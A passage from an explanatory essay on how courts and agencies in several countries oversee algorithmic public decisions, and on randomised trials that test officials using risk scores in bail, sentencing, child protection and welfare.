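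The benefits office might assess suitability by asking whether the score predicts incorrect claims or merely repeats past investigators' suspicions, and reliability by asking how often the score is wrong about lodgers. No caseworker can answer these questions from a single file, so in practice the office would have to investigate them before launch and again when the mix of claims changes. The duty would therefore apply at the setting stage, even though a court would examine it when reviewing a later decision.

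Butler describes a case that shows why such questions matter. In 2014 the Home Office asked ETS, which ran an English test for student-visa applicants, to identify people who had sent someone else to take it. ETS used a voice-recognition algorithm, which flagged 97 percent of 58,000 results as fraudulent. The Home Office relied on the flags to withdraw thousands of visas. Anyone checking the algorithm's reliability would have had to ask whether so much cheating was plausible.

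#### How strictly should a court check?

The existing duty to gather information is not demanding. In *Plantagenet Alliance*, a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that the public body decides what to investigate and how far. A judge intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal added that the wider a body's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

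As Samiul Huq explains, the legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this standard is sufficient when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks courts can keep the present standard, because once an agency relies heavily on a system, information about that system becomes central to a rational decision.

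The difference would matter most for an agency that had done some testing but not much. Suppose the benefits office checked its algorithm on 200 old claims from one town, few of them from lodgers. A judge applying the present standard might accept that a reasonable office could stop there, while a judge applying Craig's could ask whether the test was good enough for people who risk losing their homes. Huq is right that the present standard can be used against an agency that made no inquiries, but it gives weak protection against a superficial test.

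Sales also mentions a duty modelled on *Tameside*, which would include a reasonable examination of the risk of bias. Both are proposals about how the law should develop, but the Court of Appeal has already enforced a similar duty under equality law. In *Bridges*, a 2020 case about live facial recognition, it held that South Wales Police had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret, and the court did not accept commercial confidentiality as an excuse. British public bodies must consider equality before they adopt a policy and cannot leave this to a supplier.

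The court also found fault with the force's data protection impact assessment, a document that British and EU law require before any high-risk use of personal data. *Bridges* shows that a court can examine the preparations for using a system even when there is no proof that the system made a mistake about the claimant. The court ruled on whether the police had checked for bias, but did not set an acceptable error rate.

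### Britain's safeguards and the incentive to add an official

British data protection law treats fully automated decisions differently from those people make with the help of software. Article 22C of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, sets out safeguards for significant decisions based on personal data and made solely by automated processing. The person affected has the right to be informed about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Before this, as Williams explains, a public body generally needed a specific legal basis to rely wholly on automation. The new law is more permissive, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

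As Samiul Huq points out, Article 22C does not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influences the result. An agency can therefore avoid the article's safeguards by having an official review the score before a decision is made. This is reasonable if the official really decides. But people who check algorithms often add little, and a claimant can't easily find out how the caseworker reached the decision.

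Suppose caseworkers spend four minutes on each flagged claim and follow the score 98 percent of the time. They might be checking the results carefully and finding that the algorithm is very good, or they might be approving whatever they see. The statute requires anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, but it sets no minimum review time or rate of disagreement. Claimants could still appeal in the ordinary way and ask what data the office holds about them, but they would have the rights in Article 22C only if they could show that the caseworker's involvement was not meaningful.

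The delegation rule encourages the same choice, since it too is easier to satisfy when an official signs. Neither rule requires anyone senior to have considered the threshold. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, also complains in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that Britain has no single body coordinating AI regulation. The committee calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and objects that developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to prevent harm.

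### The European Union

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR likewise applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, but the Court of Justice has made it harder to avoid the rule by adding a person. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave a bank a score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have been responsible for explaining the score, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

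A public agency could face the same argument. If caseworkers nearly always refuse people with low scores, a court might treat the score as the decision. The position is less clear when caseworkers examine other evidence and still follow the score in most cases, and the ruling gives no percentage. In a 2025 case about another credit company, the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough, but a company could explain how different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation might let a claimant work out a threshold.

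#### Designing for oversight under Article 14

The AI Act addresses design more directly. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The developer must build the necessary measures into the system, identify measures for the user to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate in the circumstances, those overseeing the system must be able to:

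- understand its capacities and limits and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop it safely

Other articles require developers to manage risks, examine their data for bias and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. A public body that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to trained people with the necessary authority. Before first using the system, the body must also assess its effects on fundamental rights, identify which groups it may harm and set out what to do if that happens.

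The European Commission's online guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists some uses that determine access to essential public services as high-risk, including systems that assess eligibility for public benefits. The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable updated in October 2026, gives a starting date of 2 December 2027 for such uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The main starting date was 2 August 2026 until an amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules.

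One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A developer that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding rule. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Agencies therefore have no official standard defining "effective" oversight. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendment only postponed the problem.

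Article 14 has two gaps that matter for public agencies. It requires the design to make oversight possible but does not require evidence that decisions improve. It also applies only to AI, which the Act defines as software that infers how to produce its outputs. Automated public decisions do not necessarily involve AI (Primerano, 2026, *The transition towards a model of administrative decision based on algorithms*). A fixed formula written by officials may therefore fall outside the Act, even if it causes serious harm.

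### Advance discretion in Italy and its limits in Germany

Italian courts have gone further than English ones in treating an algorithm's design as a public decision. A 2015 school reform led Italy to recruit many teachers, and software assigned them to posts. It sent some far from home, to jobs they had not chosen, while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they wanted, and nobody could explain why.

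The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for a group of these teachers in April 2019. It welcomed automation for standardised procedures with many applications, but held that the algorithm was still a general administrative rule that people had made and the software only applied. The agency therefore had to balance the affected interests in advance, and keep testing and updating the algorithm. A judge had to be able to review how the agency had built the algorithm, including its data and the priority of each factor. The court found the procedure unlawful because nobody could understand how the software had assigned the posts.

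That December, further rulings accepted algorithms for discretionary decisions too, provided that people can understand the algorithms and that they are not the only basis for a decision and do not discriminate. Iorio (2026), in *Transparency Warranties for Algorithmic Decisions in Administrative Procedures*, infers from this case law that a human official must always adopt the final measure. A 2025 Italian law similarly allows agencies to use AI only to support a person, who remains responsible.

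Primerano describes the technical rules in an algorithm as "an ex ante exercise of discretion" that constrains what the agency does later. He sees this as an advantage because a rule chosen beforehand makes the agency's conduct easier to predict and control. In *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, Ferrari Zumbini (2026) compares several countries and finds that agencies increasingly exercise discretion through design, which raises questions of legitimacy and democratic control.

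The Italian approach gives a court a specific rule to examine. If setting a 20 percent threshold is an exercise of discretion, the office should be able to give reasons for it and show how it weighed delays for tenants against wrongful payments. The approach is harder to apply to machine learning, where officials choose the target and the data but nobody writes the rule that connects them. A court could review those choices but might learn little from reading the trained model.

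Since 2017, Germany's general law on administrative procedure has allowed an authority to fully automate a decision only if legislation permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor room for judgement in applying the law. This can cover a fixed fee, but not a decision about what is reasonable for a particular family. Separate rules govern taxes and social benefits. An authority may fully automate a benefits decision only if nothing about the case calls for an official to handle it, and must consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated procedure would miss.

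This rule forces a German authority to classify its decisions before automating them. But the distinction between full automation and decision support can again encourage the authority to add an official at the end of the process. The rule does not specify how to choose a score for that official to consult.

### Canada's checklist before launch

Canada's directive on automated decision-making also covers decision-support systems, so adding a caseworker does not exempt a federal department. Before launch, the department must complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment, the questionnaire that placed the visitor-visa system on the second of four impact levels. It must also test the data for unintended bias and consult its lawyers. Outside experts must review systems above the lowest level, and the highest levels require more human involvement.

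These are the most direct duties at the setting stage in any of these countries, but they come from government policy, not a statute. The Treasury Board can impose administrative consequences on a department that ignores the policy, but a visa applicant has a much weaker position in court. In *Haghshenas*, a 2023 case about a work permit, the applicant objected that immigration officers had used software called Chinook to process the file. The Federal Court said that an officer had made the decision, and that the court had to judge whether it was reasonable, regardless of any use of artificial intelligence.

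A statute can lead to a different result. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged five psychological tools that the Canadian prison service used to estimate risks such as reoffending. He argued that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous people. The law required the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that information about prisoners was accurate. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the service had breached this duty by using the tools for years without checking them, even though it knew of the concern. Ewert did not have to prove that his own scores were wrong. The ruling comes close to what Samiul Huq wants from *Tameside*, but it rests on an explicit duty of accuracy that many agencies do not have.

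### Robodebt and Australia's reform

Australia's Robodebt scheme was unlawful because of the method the agency chose. From 2015 to 2019, the federal government looked for welfare overpayments by comparing the income recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but tax records often showed only a total for the year or a long period of employment. If a recipient did not supply better evidence, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights.

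For example, someone might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lose the job and correctly report no income while on benefits. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, those earnings come to A$500 a fortnight. The system would count A$500 of unreported income for every fortnight on benefits and issue a demand for repayment.

An official who checked this arithmetic would have found no mistake, because the error was to treat an average as proof of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Government lawyers had warned before the launch that this did not fit the legislation. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that the debt of one recipient, Deanna Amato, was invalid. A later class action covered about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts claimed from some 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

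The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It wanted agencies to explain their systems in plain language, make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts and give people a clear way to seek review. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted the recommendations, some only in principle, and began consulting on new laws in November 2024. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General is leading the federal move to regulate these decisions.

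Existing Australian law leaves gaps. In *Pintarich* (2018), the tax office sent a man a computer-generated letter that appeared to cancel interest on his debt. A majority of the Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. Bateman's *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality* (2019) explains that public law doctrines by default place responsibility for statutory powers on a human. Until algorithms meet those doctrines' standards, he thinks lawyers should doubt claims that agencies can automate such powers.

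Adding a person to an automated process does not necessarily make it lawful. In 2021 the New South Wales Ombudsman reported on a state agency that had automatically issued orders to take unpaid fines from people's bank accounts, sometimes emptying the accounts. After complaints, the agency had an official authorise the orders in bulk. The Ombudsman received legal advice that this still did not comply with the law, because the official was not considering individual cases.

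### Could a court review a target or a threshold?

Robodebt suggests that a court can review an agency's method most easily when it conflicts with the wording of a statute. Most targets and thresholds are not so clearly right or wrong. The following table compares what the main rules require and how far a court could go:

| Rules | Main duties before launch | Who can enforce them | Could a court review a target or threshold? |
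|---|---|---|---|
| English public law | Reasonable inquiries, including a check on equality | People affected, through judicial review | Yes, but usually only for irrationality, discrimination or poor inquiry |
| UK and EU data protection law | Impact assessment for high-risk uses | Data regulators and courts | Mostly indirectly, through fairness and accuracy |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Design for oversight, data checks, rights assessment | National supervisory authorities | Indirectly, by reviewing what those authorities do |
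| Italy | A rule that people can understand and the agency can justify | Administrative courts | Yes, as an exercise of discretion |
| Germany | Legal permission for full automation | Administrative courts | Mainly through an individual decision |
| Canada | Impact assessment, bias tests, expert review of higher-impact systems | Treasury Board | Usually through an individual decision, more directly if a statute requires accuracy |
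| Australia | A method that fits the statute, with new rules pending | Courts, with ombudsmen able to investigate | Yes, if the method conflicts with the statute |

In England, a judge would be very unlikely to tell the benefits office that its threshold should be 25 percent instead of 20. The judge might ask whether anyone had considered what a six-week delay does to a tenant, or why the office had ignored evidence that the score was unreliable for lodgers. Sales suggests that courts look at whether each input has a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision, how accurate the system is in real use and how much facts outside the algorithm matter. A prediction target could fail the first test. If the office predicted the amount overpaid instead of whether a claim was incorrect, it would tend to investigate large families, whose payments are higher, and would need a good reason to do so.

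Saving money can also be an unlawful reason. In 1998 the House of Lords ruled against a council that had cut a sick girl's home tuition from five hours a week to three to save money. The law required the council to provide a suitable education, and its budget did not affect what was suitable. An office that picks 20 percent because it has staff for 150 investigations is safer if the law lets it decide how many investigations to run. It would be vulnerable to legal challenge if the resulting queue kept people from receiving benefits it had a duty to pay.

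Claimants first have to discover that a threshold exists. Ferrari Zumbini reports that French law entitles people to learn the rules behind an automated decision about them and even to see the source code. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court gave a non-profit organisation access to the code of BOSCO, a program that checks eligibility for a social subsidy. Agencies may reasonably fear that publishing a fraud threshold would help people evade it, but this is a weaker reason to hide what the algorithm predicts or how the agency weighed its errors.

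English claimants rely more on the duty of candour, under which public bodies must give the court a full account of the relevant facts. When someone challenges an automated decision, Sales would apply the duty before proceedings begin. Where there are signs of a wider fault, he suggests requiring the agency to explain how the system works, since it has the information. He also expects design documents to become more important as evidence. An office that recorded why it treated one kind of error as four times as serious as the other could use that record to defend its choice. English courts distrust reasons that officials supply only after a challenge, and an office that had accepted a supplier's default would have no others to offer.

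Claimants may also run out of time. They must normally apply for judicial review promptly, and within three months of the grounds first arising, but patterns of error may become visible only after a system has decided thousands of cases. Sales therefore wants judges to extend the limit more readily for opaque systems. Even a successful claim could come after the office has used the threshold for years, and he acknowledges that courts may hesitate to reopen every earlier decision.

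## Testing officials and algorithm together before adoption

Courts might not examine a threshold until an agency has used it for years, so the agency has good reason to test before adoption whether its officials decide better with the algorithm. In McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring game, the most accurate algorithm did not lead to the best decisions, so the accuracy that suppliers usually cite is not enough evidence. Better decisions also help only if they affect the outcome. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) argues that agencies should evaluate a predictive tool like any other policy, by comparing outcomes with and without it.

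### What a joint test measures

Suppose the benefits office randomly splits 1,000 claims into two groups of 500. Caseworkers see the score for one group only, but the software records it for both. The invented results are:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Claims investigated | 75 | 75 |
| Incorrect claims caught | 25 | 30 |
| Correct claims delayed | 50 | 45 |
| Correct claims from lodgers delayed | 20 | 24 |
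| Caseworker's time per claim | 30 minutes | 26 minutes |

When caseworkers use the score, they catch more incorrect claims, delay fewer correct ones and work faster. But they delay more claims from lodgers, which does not show up in the totals.

As before, the office has no findings on the 425 claims it paid in each group. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that random assignment solves part of it. On average, the two groups contain the same number of incorrect claims, so if caseworkers with the score caught five more, they must have paid about five fewer incorrect claims. The office can therefore estimate that the score prevented ten errors, although it still doesn't know how many remain. The method assumes that the score affects outcomes only through the decision. That would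 be false if caseworkers mentioned high scores to claimants, who then withdrew their claims.

The better and worse bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study overrode the algorithm at similar rates, so counting overrides does not show how good they are. The office should investigate a random sample of each group's claims that scored above the threshold but that caseworkers paid. If fewer of these claims are incorrect in the group that saw the score, the score has helped caseworkers choose better exceptions.

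Comparing results before and after launch is a poor substitute for testing officials and the algorithm together beforehand, because agencies often change other things at the same time. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* examined a reform that introduced a bail score. More defendants were released before trial, but most of the changes in release conditions happened before anyone had completed the score report.

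### A bail score in Dane County

That reform used the Public Safety Assessment, the score that Arnold Ventures funded. It uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risks of missing court and committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a warning flag for violence. Each jurisdiction has its own formula for turning the ratings into a recommendation. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the score from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At the first hearing after an arrest there, a court commissioner acting as judge either releases the defendant on a signed promise to return or requires a cash deposit.

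In the trial that Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, a clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and the judge received the score and recommendation only for even-numbered cases. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes lawyers added facts about the defendant's job or family. In the interim data, the judge required no cash in 705 of the 943 cases without the score and in 705 of the 948 cases with it.

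Some individual decisions changed in ways these totals don't show. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases with the score and 69.9 percent without it, but the judge made no fewer errors with the score. Following the score alone would have meant requiring cash needlessly more often than the judge did. For new violent crime, the data supported preferring the judge to the score alone if a needless demand for cash was considered at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed crime. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63.

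*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Among defendants rated 5 for the risk of a new crime, commissioners released 45 percent without cash bail when they had the score and 58 percent when they didn't. Yet new criminal activity before trial occurred in 28 percent of all cases with the score and 27 percent of those without it. The study also found no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

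Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons: the score did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well in this county, and bail seemed to deter hardly anyone. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave if released on a promise but not if they had to pay bail. If that is right, even a perfect risk score could have prevented little misconduct through bail decisions. An agency should therefore check whether the decision itself changes outcomes before it pays for a better prediction.

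The county had good reasons to run the trial. The council's chair said that untested practices could have unforeseen results locally (Dane County Community Justice Council, *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study*, 2024). But according to Clark-Bernhardt's memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (2019), the county planned to provide the score for every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020, four years before it received the trial's final results.

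#### The same score in Utah

A trial in four Utah counties shows why one county's result may not apply in another. When the judge and the score disagreed, the score was usually harsher in Dane County, but the judges were harsher in Utah. Utah judges required cash despite a recommendation to release without bail in 52.7 percent of all cases where they were not shown the score and 46.1 percent of all cases where they were. They also decided from paper files, without a hearing.

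Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 Utah cases using different weights for the harm of cash bail, new crimes and regret over unnecessary bail. The more weight they gave to cash bail, the wider the range of assumptions under which decisions with the score came out better. An agency that reports only whether its tool "improved decisions" has therefore already chosen these weights. It should publish the results for several sets of weights, including the set used to choose its threshold.

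### Sentencing in Virginia

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened after Virginia adopted a risk score for judges to use in felony sentencing. Judges changed their sentences in response, but this brought no detectable gain in public safety and did not reduce incarceration. They systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggests that they had aims besides preventing crime.

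In a 2019 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac reported that people with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores received shorter ones. Over time, judges seemed to use the scores less. A trial that ended after a few months could therefore have overstated the scores' lasting influence.

In the 2019 version, Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Racial disparities might have grown slightly, but the largest change would have been a rise in the imprisonment of defendants under 23 relative to older ones. The judges had been more lenient with young people than the tool advised. This leniency would look like a mistake in a test that measured only reoffending, although many people think youth is a reason for a lighter sentence.

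### Child protection in Colorado

The most encouraging field evidence comes from *Better Together?*, an experiment by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports to investigate. Like Allegheny County's tool, the one tested here gives each child a score from 1 to 20, but it predicts only removal from home within two years. The score summarises the family's history but does not use the new allegation, which the team reads itself.

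The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills assigned whole households at random, and children who were reported again stayed in the same group. Teams consulted the score in at least 73 percent of cases where they had access to it.

*Better Together?* measured harm using statewide hospital records, which covered children whether or not anyone had investigated their families. This reduces the problem of missing outcomes. Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though this result alone falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. An index of six kinds of hospital visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children, a statistically significant difference. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the way they combined them.

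Teams with the tool did not investigate more children overall, take significantly longer or investigate more children with high scores, but they seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Children who scored 20 but whom teams did not investigate went on to suffer harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average without the tool, compared with 0.1 with it. The improvement is uncertain because few children were in this position, but an agency needs this kind of evidence about decisions by its officials that depart from the score.

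Discussion notes suggest an explanation, as teams with the score more often mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams from piecing together a long history, so they could concentrate on what was new. Almost all the benefits came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes showed uncertainty.

Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank by 50 to 80 percent in the experiment, but the estimates are so imprecise that chance could explain the reductions. Only 170 of the children were Black. The experiment did not test the algorithm alone, because the law sometimes requires an investigation whatever the score. Grimon and Mills instead calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this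 approach would have done no better than the teams with the tool, and it would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children.

The tool cost about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year after that. Grimon and Mills estimate that it saved the public $1.25 million by preventing the maltreatment of about 20 children. This estimate is less certain than the main result because it relies on a drop in the most extreme cases of harm, an outcome they had not planned to analyse.

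In Dane County, commissioners' decisions moved closer to the algorithm's recommendations, but nothing measurable improved. Children in Colorado did better even though the teams did not follow the scores more closely. An agency that judged success by agreement with the algorithm could have drawn the wrong conclusion in both places.

### Keeping some cases for unaided decisions

A trial before launch gives an agency evidence about one period. Engstrom and Ho (2019), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose prospective benchmarking, a comparison that continues while the tool is in use. The agency reserves a random set of cases for officials to decide without the algorithm. The agency, courts and the public can then compare those decisions with the ones made using it, and correct errors in the algorithm.

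Engstrom and Ho developed the idea while studying American federal agencies. The Social Security Administration, for example, uses one tool to find disability claims that it can probably grant without a full hearing and another to find mistakes in draft decisions. Engstrom and Ho doubt that public consultation on new rules or ordinary court review can deal with such systems, and they think an expert oversight board would have similar limits.

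Agencies may choose measures that make them look good. Sunnyvale, a Californian city that President Clinton praised in 1993 for using performance measures to run its government, changed the weights in its performance index when the index fell and later dropped the overall measure. Randomly reserving some cases for officials to decide without the tool makes the comparison harder to manipulate, because it shows what they achieve on their own in the same month and with the same mix of cases.

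The benefits office could set aside 50 of its 1,000 monthly claims. The software would choose them at random before anyone saw a score, and would hide their scores from caseworkers. Someone outside the team that runs the algorithm would compare the results and publish them. At four extra minutes per claim, this would take a little over three hours of staff time a month.

The larger burden falls on claimants. If the score prevents ten errors in every 500 claims, withholding it from 50 claims a month causes about one extra error a month. Fifty claims a month may also be too few to detect a difference as small as the one percentage point in the invented test. After a year, the share of reserved claims in which caseworkers caught an error would have a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. Reserving 200 claims a month would halve that margin but cause about four extra errors a month.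 An agency could start by reserving a large share of claims and reduce it once the results are clear.

### Evidence and approval before use

Under Green's proposal, called institutional oversight, agencies would publish a written justification for an algorithm and its human check before the public approves them. Green would rule out an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, is poorly suited to the decision or is untrustworthy, even if an official checked every result. Agencies would also need evidence that the algorithm improves officials' decisions.

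At the benefits office, managers would write the justification, caseworkers would take part in the tests, and an elected council might vote after hearing from claimants. The process would take months and require skills that a small agency may not have. It would also force the office to explain its four-to-one cost ratio before the ratio delayed anyone's payments.

The best evidence comes from using the tool on real cases, but Green's rule forbids this before approval. The office could begin with closed claims, giving some caseworkers the score and others only the file. It could then run the algorithm on new claims without showing anyone the scores, and finally ask the council to approve a limited trial with an end date. Caseworkers may take more care over closed claims in a test than over live ones in a busy week, so the early steps are more useful for ruling out a bad design than for proving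 that a design is good.

Approval does not guarantee fairness either. Most voters do not claim housing benefit, and a council might accept long delays for claimants in order to save a little money. Benchmarking would at least let the council see the actual delays when deciding whether to renew approval.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went through much of this process with Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications that needed further investigation. Reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described the project in 2025, after the city gave them access. Caseworkers already chose which applications to investigate. The city hoped a model would choose more consistently than they did, find more errors and subject fewer honest applicants to investigation.

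The designers learned from the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. They used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. They chose a model that shows how much each fact adds to the score. An official would still investigate each selected application and decide whether the person qualified.

The city consulted outside experts and its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. The council objected, and its members questioned why the city was putting so much effort into suspecting applicants and whether such a model could be fair. The city went ahead with a pilot anyway. Under Green's proposal, the public would have had to approve the model first, although an advisory body's objection would not necessarily have blocked approval.

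Tests on past data had shown that the first version wrongly selected applicants with a migration background more often than others. The designers changed how much weight past cases had in training, which largely removed the difference in those data. In 2023 the city ran the adjusted model on new applications for three months. It now wrongly selected Dutch nationals and women more often. It also selected more people for investigation than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications with real problems. The city ended the project that November, after spending hundreds of thousands of euros.

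The pilot worked as intended because the city had agreed to test the model on live applications and stopped when it failed. The fairness correction had worked on old cases but not on new ones, and testing on the old data could not have revealed this. Caseworkers then went back to choosing applications themselves. The pilot's result does not show that this earlier arrangement was fair, so the caseworkers' choices should be tested in the same way.

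### Why a pilot may not predict full use

Most pilots are too small to detect modest effects. In the invented test, caseworkers caught incorrect claims in 6 percent of cases with the score and 5 percent without it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the benefits office would need about 8,100 claims in each group, which is its entire caseload for 16 months. Detecting differences between lodgers and other tenants would take even longer. If a pilot of 1,000 claims finds "no significant difference" for lodgers, the office has learned little about whether the score harms them.

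Officials may also behave differently once they see the score in every case. Raji and Liu describe three ways in which the design of a trial could affect how often officials follow a score:

- Officials who see the score in only a few cases may ignore it, to keep their decisions consistent.
- Officials who see many high-risk warnings may run out of time to act on them.
- Officials who see the score make mistakes may stop trusting it.

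A trial that shows the score in half of all cases could therefore misestimate the effect of showing it in every case. Raji and Liu support this with a mathematical model and simulations based on the Dane County data, so the size of the problem in real offices remains uncertain. The benefits office could test for it by showing the score to some teams in 20 percent of claims and to others in 80 percent. If the second group follows the score more often, the office should not assume that an average across all teams will hold after launch.

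Officials can also lose the ability to decide without the tool. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed to the drop, and nobody knows whether caseworkers would lose skill at a similar rate.

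Skill loss would also distort benchmarking. Suppose unaided caseworkers make errors on 15 percent of claims at launch and 20 percent five years later, while those using the score stay at 13 percent. The score's advantage would seem to grow from two percentage points to seven, although decisions made with it had not improved. The office should keep the launch figures and compare new results with those too. Reserved claims may help to preserve skill if every caseworker gets some, but with 50 claims a month and 25 caseworkers, each would get only two.

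### Buying a finished product

Many agencies buy or borrow an algorithm that someone else has built. They may have no say over what it predicts, but they can still test it with their own officials. In Colorado, the tool's designers had agreed with the county not to disclose which facts the final model used. Grimon and Mills could still measure its effects because the software could hide the score for randomly chosen families while still recording it.

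The contract should require those two functions and give the agency the right to publish the results. It should also let the agency withdraw without a large penalty if the test goes badly, since managers who have already paid for five years are unlikely to welcome bad news. Small agencies could share the cost of a trial, but they have reason to report each agency's results separately, because Dane County and Utah showed opposite patterns.

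The contract needs a separate clause on updates. A supplier may replace the model a year after the trial, and the new version may be more accurate but make different mistakes, which caseworkers have not learned to notice. The clause should require the supplier to give notice of any change that affects scores, and let the agency keep the old version while it tests the new one on a random share of cases.
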